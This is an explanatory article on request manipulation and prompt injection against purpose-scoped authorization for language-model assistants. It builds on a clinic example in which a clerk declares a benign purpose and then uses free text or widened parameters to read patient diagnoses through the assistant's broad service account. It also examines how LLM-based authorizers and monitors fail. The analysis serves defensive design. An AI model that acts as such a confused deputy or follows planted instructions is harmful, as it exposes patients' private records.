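# Request manipulation against purpose-scoped AI authorization

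## How purpose-scoped authorization for AI systems works

Purpose-scoped authorization is a form of access control in which a system releases data only for a purpose that the requester, a person or program, has declared in advance. For example, a hospital can let a program read telephone numbers to send appointment reminders but not to run a fundraising campaign. Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models because these models often need personal records to draft letters or answer questions from staff. In a request manipulation attack, the requester declares an acceptable purpose, receives authorization, and then uses the wording or settings of the request to make the model read or disclose data that the purpose does not cover.

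### Who may do what to which data

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, authorization and access control, which are often confused in everyday speech, by how each can fail. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether policy allows that party to carry out that action. Access control is the model and machinery that express and enforce that decision. For example, a database can correctly verify that a request came from the hospital's scheduling program, even though that program should not be shown a diagnosis.

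A conventional access request names an actor, a resource and an action (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025, *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*). Policy rules allow or deny requests based on these elements. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a job, such as receptionist or pharmacist, and everyone who holds the job gets them. Attribute-based access control adds other facts to the rule, such as the actor's security clearance, the confidentiality of the record or the time of day.

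Programs that call other programs over the internet commonly use OAuth, a standard under which the caller presents a token carrying a list of coarse permissions called scopes, such as "read records" or "export records". In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent (a model that can call outside tools and act on the results) to which an organisation has granted scopes for reading, exporting, creating and deleting because its various workflows need them. When a user asks to see the current period's records, the request justifies only reading, but the token also permits a bulk export. According to Zhu and Wang, static scopes are a poor guide to what an integration should do at a given moment because they cover everything it may ever do.

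Larger systems also split the work between two components. A policy decision point holds the rules and decides whether to allow an operation. An enforcement point sits in front of the data or service and lets the operation through or stops it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) sets out a standard for the messages between the two. According to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, the enforcement point's message can describe the subject, the resource, the action and any relevant context, and the reply is allow or deny, sometimes with a condition such as masking certain fields. The split lets an organisation change its policy without rewriting its applications, but the quality of the decision depends on which facts the enforcement point sends.

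### What a purpose adds

Roles, attributes and scopes all start from the actor, whereas privacy promises usually limit the purposes for which data may be used. Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* gives the example of a typical company statement that it will use customer information for billing and for resolving problems with the service. The statement restricts why employees may look at the information without specifying which employees may do so. To enforce such a promise, a system has to be able to store and compare reasons for access.

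The first well-known design came from IBM. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) describes a hypothetical online bookseller whose database attaches to each customer record the purposes the customer has agreed to. Alice agrees only to "purchase", while Bob also agrees to "registration" and "recommendations". Each query carries a purpose tag. Before running a query, the database checks that the user may issue queries for that purpose and that the purpose covers every field the query touches. While the query runs, the database hides any record whose purposes do not include the tag, so a query tagged "recommendations" returns Bob's books but not Alice's.

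Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, turned purpose into an access-control model in its own right, and Byun and Li's article gives that model its fullest form. Purposes form a tree: "marketing" sits below "general purpose", and "third-party marketing" sits below "marketing". Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, AIP, and a set of prohibited ones, PIP. The purposes for which anyone may actually use the data are

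IP* = AIP↓ − PIP↕

where AIP↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything beneath them in the tree, and PIP↕ contains the prohibited purposes together with everything above and beneath them. An access is compliant if and only if its purpose belongs to IP*. Suppose a label allows "general purpose" and prohibits "third-party marketing". A query for administration passes. A query for marketing fails, although nobody prohibited marketing by name, because marketing in general would include the third-party kind.

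Byun and Li's design enforces purpose limits by rewriting database queries. The user adds a clause such as "FOR marketing" to an ordinary query, and the system inserts a compliance check for each labelled item that the query uses. A customer who allows marketing to use her name but not her telephone number is left out of the results of a query for both. The check must also cover the query's conditions, not just the columns it displays. For example, a user might request, for third-party marketing, the names of customers who earn more than 100,000, when the policy allows names to be used for that purpose but not income. If the system checked only the displayed column, it would return the names and so disclose who earns more than 100,000.

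In this design, users state the purpose themselves. Byun and Li concede that this alone would require complete trust in the users, so they add a check that the user's role may invoke the stated purpose. It is harder to check whether that purpose is the true one. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Privacy Policy Profile Version 1.0* (2015), an extension to a widely used policy language, keeps the basic comparison of purposes. It defines one attribute for the purpose of collection and another for the purpose of access, and its sample rule denies access unless the two match. Database researchers still build on the model. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) uses the querier and purpose together to determine whether a policy applies.

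*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces how work on language models inherited this approach through a second idea, contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. Those norms depend on the sender, recipient, relationship and purpose together, so a careful system records who will receive the data as well as why. AirGapAgent, one design in this tradition, gives a conversational agent only the user data its task needs, so an adversary who persuades the agent to share data can extract less.

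### Purpose limitation in law

The legal principle predates the software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 1980 guidelines, which OASIS reprints in its profile, called on those collecting personal data to specify their purposes by the time they collected it, and to limit later use to those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this principle binding law. Organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. The article allows further processing for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, lists similar provisions in South Africa, China, California and elsewhere.

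This principle is hard to reduce to a database check. Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that "incompatible" is an open-textured term, and their own system leaves such judgements to a privacy expert while software draws the logical consequences. The law also governs how data is used after access, whereas a conventional access-control system applies its policy only once, directly before granting access. Usage control, a later extension, keeps evaluating the authorization during use and can withdraw it, but van Binsbergen and colleagues observe that usage control systems have not addressed purpose. An operator can therefore break the law even when every access check passes, if someone reads a record they are authorized to read and then uses it for an incompatible purpose.

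### One request, from declaration to output

From here on, the example is a clinic that runs an assistant built on a language model. The clinic's policy authorizes the assistant for "appointment reminders", a purpose that covers 3 fields (name, telephone number, appointment time) for the 40 patients due tomorrow, or 120 values. The assistant reaches the database through a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a member of staff. This account can read 12 fields, including diagnosis and medication, for all 10,000 patients. That is 120,000 values, a thousand times what the purpose covers. The clinic gave the account this access because the same assistant also helps doctors with referral letters and the billing office with insurance queries.

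When a front-desk clerk wants to send appointment reminders, her software first submits a declaration, which is a structured request with typed fields. It lists the clerk's account as the requester, "appointment reminders" as the purpose, the patient records as the resource, "read" as the action, and the patients as the recipients. The decision point checks whether a front-desk role may invoke this purpose and looks up the data scope, meaning the records and fields that go with the purpose. In this case, it allows the request.

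The system then issues a grant, a record or token showing that it authorized the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as the delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. It matters a good deal how many of those conditions the grant includes. A full grant lists the 3 fields, the 40 patients, the recipients and an expiry time, while a minimal one records only that the clerk's request for reminders passed.

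Next the application assembles the model input, the whole text that the model receives. It contains the developer's fixed instructions, prompt parameters such as tomorrow's date, any free text the clerk has typed (perhaps a line about parking to add to each message), and data from the records. The decision point received these as separate fields or not at all, but the model receives them as one continuous text. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes the result in agents as a single shared planning channel, in which every input has equal influence regardless of how much trust its source deserves.

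Some applications read the data before this point and paste the records into the model input. Others read it after, when the model produces a call to a database tool and the application executes it. Either way, the query runs under the service account. An enforcement point that compares the query with a full grant will return at most 120 values, while one that checks only the account's credentials will return any of the 120,000, because the account is authorized to read them all.

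In the last step, the model writes forty messages and the application sends them. This step needs its own authorization decision because, as Zhou and Zhang stress, permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. Even an assistant that read only the 120 values could wrongly disclose information by putting one patient's appointment in another patient's message.

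### The hostile requester and the outsider

Suppose the clerk wants to see a neighbour's diagnosis. She is now a hostile requester, someone who holds valid but limited access and tries to exceed it. She declares "appointment reminders", a task her role does allow, and the decision point approves. She then asks for medical details in the free-text box, or changes the patient-selection parameter to reach beyond tomorrow's list. If no enforcement point limits the read to the 3 fields and 40 patients, the query runs with the service account's rights and succeeds. The authorization check worked as designed, but it did not examine the part of the request that carried the attack.

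She might also stay inside the scope and copy the forty telephone numbers for a friend who sells insurance. This is in-scope misuse, and tighter limits on what she can read would not prevent it. Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2002 with Mallory, a fictional customer-service employee of the bookseller. The field check stops Mallory from reading credit card numbers, but both the field check and the record check let Mallory steal customers' email addresses, because customer service reads those every day. They proposed a detector that compares each query with past behaviour. Customer-service staff normally look at unfulfilled orders and at fewer than 1,000 records a day, so the detector would flag a wholesale theft. A thief who took a few addresses a day from open orders would still match the normal pattern.

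Prompt injection is a better-known attack on language models than request manipulation. The attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows it instead of the instructions it should follow. The injection is direct if the user types the text, and indirect if an outsider plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or, at the clinic, the comments box of a patient's intake form. The outsider has no account or grant and depends on an honest member of staff to run the model. Request manipulation through free text is often direct injection. But a clerk who merely widens a date range injects no instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would miss the change.

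Defences against outside attackers can fail when the attacker is the user. Zhu and Wang list the malicious user and the external-content attacker as separate adversaries, and their design centres on a short-lived certificate that software derives only from the authenticated user's message. Attachments and retrieved text cannot add authority to the certificate, so a planted instruction to export all records fails even if the model obeys it. When the authenticated user is the attacker, however, the certificate is derived from the attacker's own words, and the only remaining limit is the static policy, which the certificate can narrow but never widen. At the clinic, a static policy as broad as the service account's access would still let the curious clerk get most of what she wants.

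Security researchers have long called the underlying fault the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites it. Likewise, the clinic's clerk cannot read diagnoses but the service account can, and the assistant runs her request with the account's rights. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content exploits the human user's authority. In request manipulation, the user exploits the authority of the organisation that deployed the assistant and gave it credentials.

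An out-of-scope read is not by itself evidence of hostility. Roles have precise boundaries, but people instruct agents in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and depends on context. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) starts from that contrast and measures whether agents stay within what their users granted when no adversary is present. A clerk's careless instruction may trigger the same query as a deliberately manipulative one, and an enforcement point at the database should stop both.

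"Request manipulation" is a descriptive name, and the literature has no settled term for the whole attack. Papers describe parts of it as a confused-deputy failure when they focus on whose authority the program used, as an authorization-context gap when they focus on information the deciding component never received, and as a scope violation when they count the data released. Zhu and Wang use "intent-tool mismatch" for a tool call that the credentials permit but the user's request does not.

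## Why the authorization system and the model see different requests

Request manipulation is possible because the clerk can change the text that the model receives without changing the typed fields that the decision point checks.

### One decision, many inputs

Let s be the structured request. The decision point computes a function D(s), which returns allow or deny. In the standard that Gazitt and colleagues edited, the subject, resource and action are compulsory and the context is optional. There is no standard field for purpose, so an organisation that wants one has to add it. Trimpe's *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, the Dutch government's version of the standard, lets an organisation record the purpose in an optional property of the action. The property points to an entry in the organisation's record of processing activities, the inventory of data uses that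 European law requires. In the clinic's s, it would point to the entry for appointment reminders.

The model acts on something else. Let f stand for the requester's free text and R for the data that the application retrieves. The application builds the model input x from all three:

x = assemble(s, f, R)

*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) similarly splits a model's input into the user's prompt, external context and the available tools. It treats the output as a probability distribution that depends on the whole input. A change in f can therefore change what the model does even when s stays the same.

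From here the argument takes four steps.

1. D takes s as its only argument, so two requests with the same s get the same answer, however different their free text.
2. If D(s) is allow, D has in effect allowed s together with every possible f.
3. The operations that the model asks for depend on x, and so on f. The application carries out those that its credentials permit. Call the set of operations the credentials permit C.
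4. The requester chooses f. She can therefore obtain anything in C that some choice of f will make the model ask for.

D used the purpose, but the last two steps don't refer to it. x may still include it, as an instruction from the developer to help only with reminders, and a well-trained model will often comply. The clerk then gets less than the whole of C. But no rule fixes how much less, and the clinic cannot work it out in advance, so C is the only limit it can state with confidence.

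At the clinic, the purpose covers 120 values (3 fields for each of 40 patients), but the service account can read all 120,000 values in C (12 fields for each of 10,000 patients). The other 119,880 values, 99.9% of C, are exposed even though they lie outside the purpose. They stay exposed unless something else, such as a row and field filter at the database, makes C smaller.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes how an outside attacker can exploit the same weakness. Agents often work with credentials that stay valid for a whole session, so an injected instruction only has to redirect an agent that already has permission. The clerk is in the same position, with the advantage that she writes part of the input herself. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to the separation between the user who asks, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that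 answers, which may be four different parties. They argue that the system should decide whether to authorize each call as the model makes it, instead of relying on one broad credential issued at the start.

The decision point also cannot independently verify s. Gazitt and colleagues' standard assumes that the decision point must trust the enforcement point to send correct values, because the enforcement point is responsible for carrying out the decision anyway. If the clinic's application reports a read of appointment times but runs a wider query, the decision point answers correctly, but only about the reported read.

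Payments have the same gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a shopping agent buy things for a user under signed mandates, which are tokens that authorize a particular purchase. Aviv (2026) found in *Beyond the Mandate* that the signatures protect the details of a transaction after signing, but not the messages and tool results that shaped it beforehand. A validly signed mandate can therefore describe a purchase the user never wanted.

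### The permitted set and the intended use

*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) describes this kind of mismatch exactly. The paper is about cryptography rather than language models. It covers secrets such as keys and payment tokens, which people issue for a purpose but which usually allow much more. In one example, a hospital gives an analytics firm a key to compute infection rates, but the key decrypts every patient record. The clinic's service account has the same defect, and the paper's definitions fit it well.

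They order purposes by how much each one permits. P′ ⊑ P means that P′ is at most as permissive as P, so "reminders for tomorrow's morning patients" comes below "reminders for tomorrow's patients". At the top of the order is a purpose that permits everything and at the bottom one that permits nothing. Each purpose P has a permitted set A(P), the operations that the mechanism allows under it. (Mittal and Thakkar call this the admissible set, or proxy.) Narrowing a purpose must never add operations:

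if P′ ⊑ P, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The issuer separately declares an intended use I(P), the operations that P is meant to cover. The permitted set A(P) is sound if A(P) ⊆ I(P) for every purpose P, which rules out false permits. It is complete if A(P) ⊇ I(P) for every P, which rules out false denials. When both hold, A(P) = I(P) and the permitted set is exact.

If reading one value counts as one operation, I(reminders) has 120 members. If the clinic's enforcement point checks only the service account's credentials, A(reminders) has 120,000. That set is complete because it contains all 120, but unsound because it contains 119,880 others. If an administrator overcorrects and leaves out the telephone numbers, A(reminders) shrinks to 80 and becomes sound but incomplete, and nobody can send a reminder. The front desk will complain about missing telephone numbers within the hour, whereas surplus permissions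 cause no trouble until someone uses them. This probably explains why many service accounts have access as broad as the clinic's.

Mittal and Thakkar define a scheme's failure using a game against an adversary, a standard device in cryptography. The adversary may ask for secrets for any purposes it likes, and it wins if it then achieves an operation outside the intended use of every purpose it asked for. The scheme is therefore broken if the adversary can find even one operation o that, for some purpose P, is in A(P) but not in I(P). It asks for a secret for P, uses the secret in the ordinary way to perform o, and wins without forging anything or breaking any code.

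The word "reachable" matters in cryptography, where a false permit might exist but be too hard to find. The clerk at the clinic needs no skill to find one, because the clerk knows that patients have diagnoses.

Their example of a build server shows why ordinary testing can miss the fault. A company wants a key that signs only releases of one project, but its policy language can check only whether a file's name begins with the project's prefix. The key will therefore also sign a malicious file with the right name. The signature scheme still passes its own security test, because that test covers only attempts to sign files that break the prefix rule. It fails Mittal and Thakkar's test, which counts a signature on any file the issuer did not mean to cover as a failure. Similarly, the clinic could test its decision point against its written policy for a year and find no errors.

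### Confinement, mediation and accountability

Mittal and Thakkar distinguish three regimes for holding someone to an intended use. Under confinement, no attacker with realistic computing power can perform an operation outside that use. Under mediation, such an operation is feasible, but a trusted component refuses it. Under accountability, the holder can use a secret more often than allowed, but a trace afterwards identifies who was responsible.

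They illustrate all three with a single payment token. A user wants an assistant to pay one invoice of at most $50, to one merchant, this week. The purpose is a triple (M, C, T) of merchant, cap and time window, where C is an amount of money, not the clinic's credentials. It permits a payment of amount a to merchant M′ at time t if and only if M′ is M or one of its outlets, a ≤ C, and t falls within T. The permitted set is exact here because the user means to allow these payments and no others.

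Confinement governs delegation. The bank signs the original purpose, with its $50 cap, together with a public key. If the assistant passes part of the job to a subcontractor, it adds a certificate naming a narrower purpose, say with a $20 cap, and a new key. The subcontractor cannot raise the cap back to $50 without forging a signature. It also cannot remove the last certificate and present the shorter chain, because spending requires a signature with the key at the end of the chain, and the subcontractor never received the earlier key. Mittal and Thakkar prove that anyone who could get around these limits could also forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash, both of which cryptographers believe infeasible.

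Mediation happens when someone spends the token and the merchant checks the amount, the date and its own identity against the purpose. This protects the user only if the merchant runs the check.

Accountability deals with spending the same token twice. A merchant that keeps no records cannot tell a second presentation from a first, so the token makes the second one revealing. Each payment discloses two numbers,

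r₁ = usd + a₁ and r₂ = sd + a₂ (modulo a large prime)

where u leads back to the account that withdrew the token, s is a secret of this token, a₁ and a₂ are random numbers that hide the other terms, and d is a value computed afresh from the details of each payment. After one payment, a₁ and a₂ still do their hiding. A second payment uses the same a₁ and a₂ with a different value d′, so subtraction removes them:

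r₁ − r₁′ = us(d − d′) and r₂ − r₂′ = s(d − d′)

Dividing the first difference by the second gives u, which the bank uses to look up the account. This doesn't prevent the second payment, but it identifies who made it. Limiting the number of uses requires either this kind of arrangement or a checker that records past uses. Mittal and Thakkar prove their results for each regime separately and leave open whether the guarantees can be combined into one.

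Almost all current AI systems fall under mediation. In one variety, the holder carries the secret and a verifier checks it when it is presented. Mittal and Thakkar put OAuth tokens in this group. Payment mandates for agents belong there too, since *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes them as signed, expiring, narrowly scoped tokens much like those of OAuth. In the other variety, a monitor keeps the secret and never hands it over. The clinic's assistant resembles this arrangement, because the application holds the database password and runs queries on the model's behalf. *AgentCap* also uses mediation, placing a gate with fixed rules between an agent and its tools.

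A limit enforced by a mediator no longer holds if someone bypasses the mediator. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) makes this point about several well-known defences for agents, which constrain what the agent decides or which tools it may call, but not what a signed payment credential permits once it has left the agent. At the clinic, nobody bypasses the mediator, but it enforces the wrong permitted set.

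If the clinic wanted confinement instead, the nearest cryptographic tool would be functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one computation on encrypted data and nothing else. The analytics firm could then learn infection rates without being able to read a record. However, the strongest form of this guarantee is impossible for general functions when any number of key holders may pool their keys. A more basic difficulty is that a model writing to a patient needs the name and appointment time in readable form, and no key can take back data that someone has already read. Mittal and Thakkar call this the release problem. They see only two ways to address it, and construct neither: keep the readable data inside sealed hardware, which is a kind of mediation, or trace misuse afterwards. The clinic could still use the payment token's delegation rule, so that an agent passing work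 to another agent could narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. The database would have to check that delegated authority.

Accountability is also incomplete. The payment token's form of accountability concerns how often someone uses a secret, not which operations they perform, so it only loosely resembles an ordinary access log. In the clinic, every query runs under the service account, so the log can't be used to trace a query to a clerk unless the application also records whose request led to it.

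### Operations, not reasons

All three regimes work on operations. A mechanism can check that someone paid $50 to a given merchant on a given day, but not why. Mittal and Thakkar point out that the same payment may settle an invoice or be a bribe. Their theorems assume, but do not prove, that the declared intended use captures the human purpose.

Even an exact permitted set therefore leaves the clinic open to in-scope misuse. The clerk who copies forty telephone numbers for her friend in insurance performs 40 of the 120 permitted reads, and each of the 40 is in both A(reminders) and I(reminders). Adding a purpose field to s does not help, because the field contains the reason she gave.

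Scoping is still useful despite this limit. Reducing the permitted set from 120,000 values to 120 cuts the most a dishonest clerk can take under one grant by a factor of a thousand. Organisations have to deal with the remaining misuse through supervision and discipline, as they always have.

Someone also has to write the permitted set and check it against the intended use, and Mittal and Thakkar acknowledge that cryptography does not remove this work. The clinic would no longer need to trust a monitor to obey its instructions, but it would still have to trust that whoever wrote them got them right.

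### Typed messages and natural language

It is hard to derive the set of permitted actions from an instruction in ordinary language. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent told "Handle my travel", which does not settle the spending limit, the acceptable airports or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish task scoping, which limits the jobs an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it may access. Conventional software enforces resource limits reliably because resources are discrete and an administrator can list them, whereas tasks are open-ended and hard to list. South and colleagues accept that structured rules can grow long, need rewriting for each new system and suit open-ended tasks badly. But they judge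 natural language too unreliable to serve as a policy by itself, so they still recommend structured rules as the foundation, with a language model drafting them from plain instructions and a person reviewing the draft.

A declared purpose describes a task, and the clinic's list of 3 fields and 40 patients translates that task into a set of resources. This translation lets software enforce the purpose, but it can also introduce errors.

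Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, argue that vagueness is not the only difference between natural language and typed messages. They compared third-party apps that share a single ChatGPT conversation with programs on an ordinary operating system. On Android, programs exchange typed messages, and a component called a reference monitor checks every exchange. It can compare the message type, the field values and the sender's permissions with a fixed policy, so the result is the same every time and does not depend on what the message means. Suppose a hotel app returns a list of hotels in Osaka to the ChatGPT conversation, with a remark that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. That remark may be a helpful note or a planted instruction, and no fixed rule can reject the planted version without also rejecting harmless notes.

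A second difference is that an operating system's kernel can route a message without acting on its contents, whereas a language model must read a text to judge it. Because a model also receives its instructions by reading text, the text it is judging can alter its judgment.

Wang and colleagues support this with a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, for any behaviour a model has some probability of showing, there are prompts that bring it out. The proof doesn't show that a clerk could find one. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which no known defence could reliably keep a model from producing the word "purple", though an ordinary program can easily search a finished text for it. So fixed rules can check a text's form but not its meaning, and the clerk can ask about her neighbour in many ways without using the word "diagnosis".

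Typed messages do not solve everything either. A date range is well formed whether it covers one day or ten years, and a field of type "text" accepts any text. But typed messages let a policy set limits on values, which software can apply without interpreting anything.

### Letting the decision point read the prompt

One could address D's ignoring f by giving it f as an input. The AuthZEN format allows this, since an application can put further attributes in the context object. D(s, f) could then refuse a request for reminders if the request's text asks about a diagnosis. *Chain-of-Authorization* takes a similar view, that a decision should depend on both the user's permissions and the knowledge the query calls for.

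D(s, f) would catch some attacks that D(s) misses. But fixed rules cannot evaluate the meaning of f, so D(s, f) has to contain a language model. Instead of applying a rule as D(s) does, it estimates the meaning of text written by the person it is supposed to restrain, with some rate of error.

*ToolFence* (2026) is an example of such a check. A model acting as judge receives the authenticated user's request and one proposed tool call at a time, including the call's arguments. It allows or denies the call, and denies it when uncertain. Its instructions tell it to allow an action if the user's request asks for that action's effect. This rule is sensible against an outsider who has planted an instruction in a web page, but it favors allowing the clerk's call, because she asks for the diagnosis and the call that fetches it serves that request. To stop her, the judge would have to compare her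 request with the declared purpose, which is a vaguer comparison. A line about parking clearly belongs in an appointment reminder, but a request to mention what the appointment is for is harder to judge, since many real reminders include this and yet it may reveal a diagnosis.

An authorizer sometimes decides better when it reads less. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studies agents whose long histories are compressed into summaries. In its main runs, which used a small model to write the summaries, a defence called Progent blocked injections before compression, but afterwards they succeeded about as often as they did against an agent with no defence. In the paper's remedy, the agent reads the summary, while the authorizer receives only the user's own messages, authenticated on arrival and preserved unchanged. No attacker's action went through in 40 attacked episodes,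 though that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The design also withstood eight attacks adapted to it. Showing the authorizer and the model different things can therefore be protective, but only when the hostile text is in R and not in f, as with Zhu and Wang's certificate.

*FAVA* (2026) combines a language model with fixed rules. The model translates the task into structured permissions, and a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then applies the rules to make the decision. The paper says its formal guarantee begins only after the translation. If the clerk's wording leads the model to list diagnosis among the fields that reminders need, the solver will apply its rules correctly to the wrong permissions.

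The clinic can also check the model's data requests instead of the clerk's prose. To get data, the model has to produce a tool call or a query, which is again a typed message with named fields and particular patients. An enforcement point can compare it with the permitted set of 3 fields and 40 patients without interpreting what the clerk wrote or why. In effect, the system checks whether each read is acceptable rather than whether f is. This works well for reads but less well for messages the assistant sends, because a typed check can confirm that a message is going to the right telephone number but not what information its text reveals.

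## How a declared purpose can be checked

An enforcement point that compares each read with the permitted set uses the purpose field to choose that set. If the clerk's request gives the purpose as "appointment reminders", the clinic applies the limit of 3 fields and 40 patients, but if it gives "referral letter", the limit is wider and includes diagnosis. A clerk who can get a false purpose accepted may not need to manipulate anything afterwards. How easily she can get it accepted depends on who or what fills in the field.

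### Where the purpose comes from

In the simplest arrangement, the requester types the purpose, as in Byun and Li's "FOR marketing" clause, so a hostile requester can enter whatever she likes. A menu of permitted purposes stops her from using her own wording, but it also shows her which answers the system will accept.

Alternatively, a developer can fix the purpose in code. The clinic might build a "send reminders" button that always submits "appointment reminders", so the clerk decides only when to press it. The label stays true as long as the button's code does nothing else. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes a strict version by Hayati and Abadi, in which programmers label each input with the purposes it may serve and each unit of code with its purpose. The compiler rejects any program in which an input could reach code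 for a purpose not on its label. This works for ordinary code, which does the same job each time. But a function that calls a language model could carry the label "reminders" and pass the compiler, even though the clerk's free text makes the model do something else. Some policy languages leave the developer to check the purpose. van Binsbergen and colleagues note that one of them, EPAL, takes the purpose as settled before it evaluates the policy and relies on the application to validate it.

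A system can also derive the purpose from the requester's role or place in a workflow. Suppose the clinic's scheduling software opens a reminder task each afternoon for the next day's patients, and only that task can invoke the purpose. To misuse it, the clerk would have to create the circumstances that produce it. This may be easy at a front desk, since she could book a false appointment for her neighbour. But she would get a telephone number, not a diagnosis, and the false booking would remain in the calendar.

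Finally, a model can fill in the purpose field instead of the user, by inferring the purpose from her request. She still writes the request, so if she can see that it failed, she can rephrase it and try again.

### Why a plausible purpose passes

A system can verify most parts of a request when it arrives. The clerk's password supports her claim about who she is, and the staff list shows her job. But her purpose is a claim about what she will do with the data later, so the system has nothing to compare it with yet.

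Most systems don't attempt the comparison. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) describes purposes' lack of meaning as one of the field's most serious problems, because policies usually treat them as bare identifiers. Software can check that the label on the request matches the label on the data, but the label doesn't describe what a person with that purpose would do. To fix this, the paper defines a purpose as a workflow, using a logic that can express which actions must come before others. The system then checks both that the user may perform this action on this data for this purpose and that the purpose can still be achieved. If a clinic employee asked for telephone numbers to send reminders but had no permission to send messages, the second check would fail. It would pass for the curious clerk, who can send reminders whether or not she intends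 to.

A broad purpose makes a false claim even easier. Tschantz and colleagues quote a Bank of America policy that lets employees access customer information "for business purposes only", which excludes very little that an employee might do at work. If the clinic replaced its separate purposes with a single one called "patient administration", the permitted set would have to include everything needed for reminders, referral letters and insurance queries. The clerk could then read her neighbour's diagnosis within that set and would hardly need to lie.

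European law requires an organisation to state its purpose specifically enough for the people whose data it holds to judge what processing will take place, as van Binsbergen and colleagues explain. If a clinic tells a patient that the purpose is "appointment reminders", the patient can guess which fields it will read. "Patient administration" is too vague for that, and too vague for an engineer to write a tight filter from.

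### Limits on who may claim a purpose

Byun and colleagues' role check would let the clinic's front desk claim reminders but not treatment. According to Tschantz and colleagues, such a check is exact only if the purpose amounts to a fixed set of actions that someone may perform in any order and in any circumstances. Reminders come close to this, but treatment does not, because whether a physician is opening a record for treatment depends on the patient's condition and on what the physician has already done. The role check also doesn't settle how to decide which purposes belong to which role. Hospitals use it anyway, and some let physicians open any record to avoid delays in emergencies, then look for abuse afterwards.

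Workflow checks use more of the context. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He may be sending a patient's record to the practice for treatment if he has already taken an X-ray, but not if he hasn't, since the practice would have nothing to analyse. His role and action are the same in both cases, so a check can tell them apart only by using the order of events.

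The clinic could apply the same idea with little effort. Its software could accept the reminder purpose only for a patient who has an appointment tomorrow, and only until the reminder is sent. The clerk could not then declare that purpose for a patient with no booking, or use it again a week later. If the clerk's neighbour has an appointment tomorrow, however, the workflow check passes, and only the field limit prevents the clerk from seeing the neighbour's diagnosis.

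### Language models as reviewers

Someone has to write down roles and workflows in advance. Organisations that receive varied data requests have usually sent them to a human reviewer, who compares the stated purpose with policy. Researchers have now tried giving some of this work to a language model.

Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, built a controller around Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A request names a user, a dataset and a purpose. The model goes through six stages:

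1. It extracts the purpose, the retention period and any planned sharing from the request.
2. It checks the user's identity, role and clearance.
3. It looks up how sensitive the dataset is.
4. It tests whether the user has a legitimate business need.
5. It maps the request to the relevant laws and internal policies.
6. It combines the results into approve, deny or conditional, where conditional means access subject to stated controls.

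In the paper's running example, an analyst wants a year of transactions to train a model that predicts which customers will leave. Company policy forbids using raw personal data for modelling, so the request is allowed on two conditions. The analyst must replace personal details with tokens, and must get the data protection officer's approval before the data leaves the region.

Ten fixed rules, which the paper calls hard gates, can overrule the model. For example, they deny a request that has no stated purpose or that would share data outside the company without an agreement. The controller also denies a request when it finds no relevant policy.

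Al Mandalawi and colleagues tested the controller on 14 invented cases. It should have approved 4, denied 5 and given conditions for 5. The model alone decided 10 correctly. In three of its four errors, it gave conditions for requests it should have denied: a vague request for broad customer data, a request for profit margins from someone without clearance, and a plan to share data with a third party without an agreement. The gates turned all three into denials, which brought the score to 13. In the fourth, the model approved a request for historical sales trends that should have carried conditions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 14 is wide, from 69% to 99%. The paper gives the model's false approval rate before the gates as 3 out of 5, but its formula counts only outright approvals, and there were none among those five cases. The model was too lenient, but less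 so than the reported rate suggests.

These results concern requests whose stated facts are true. The gate that stopped the vague request checks whether a purpose is present, but none of the ten gates checks whether the purpose is honest. None of the eight cases the paper describes involves a requester who gives a false but well-chosen reason. If a clerk falsely wrote "confirm contact details for tomorrow's patients", the model would have no ground for refusing, because the purpose is specific, ordinary and fits her role.

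The conditional answer is more promising against her than judging her purpose. If the clinic releases records with the diagnosis removed, the removal works whatever she intends.

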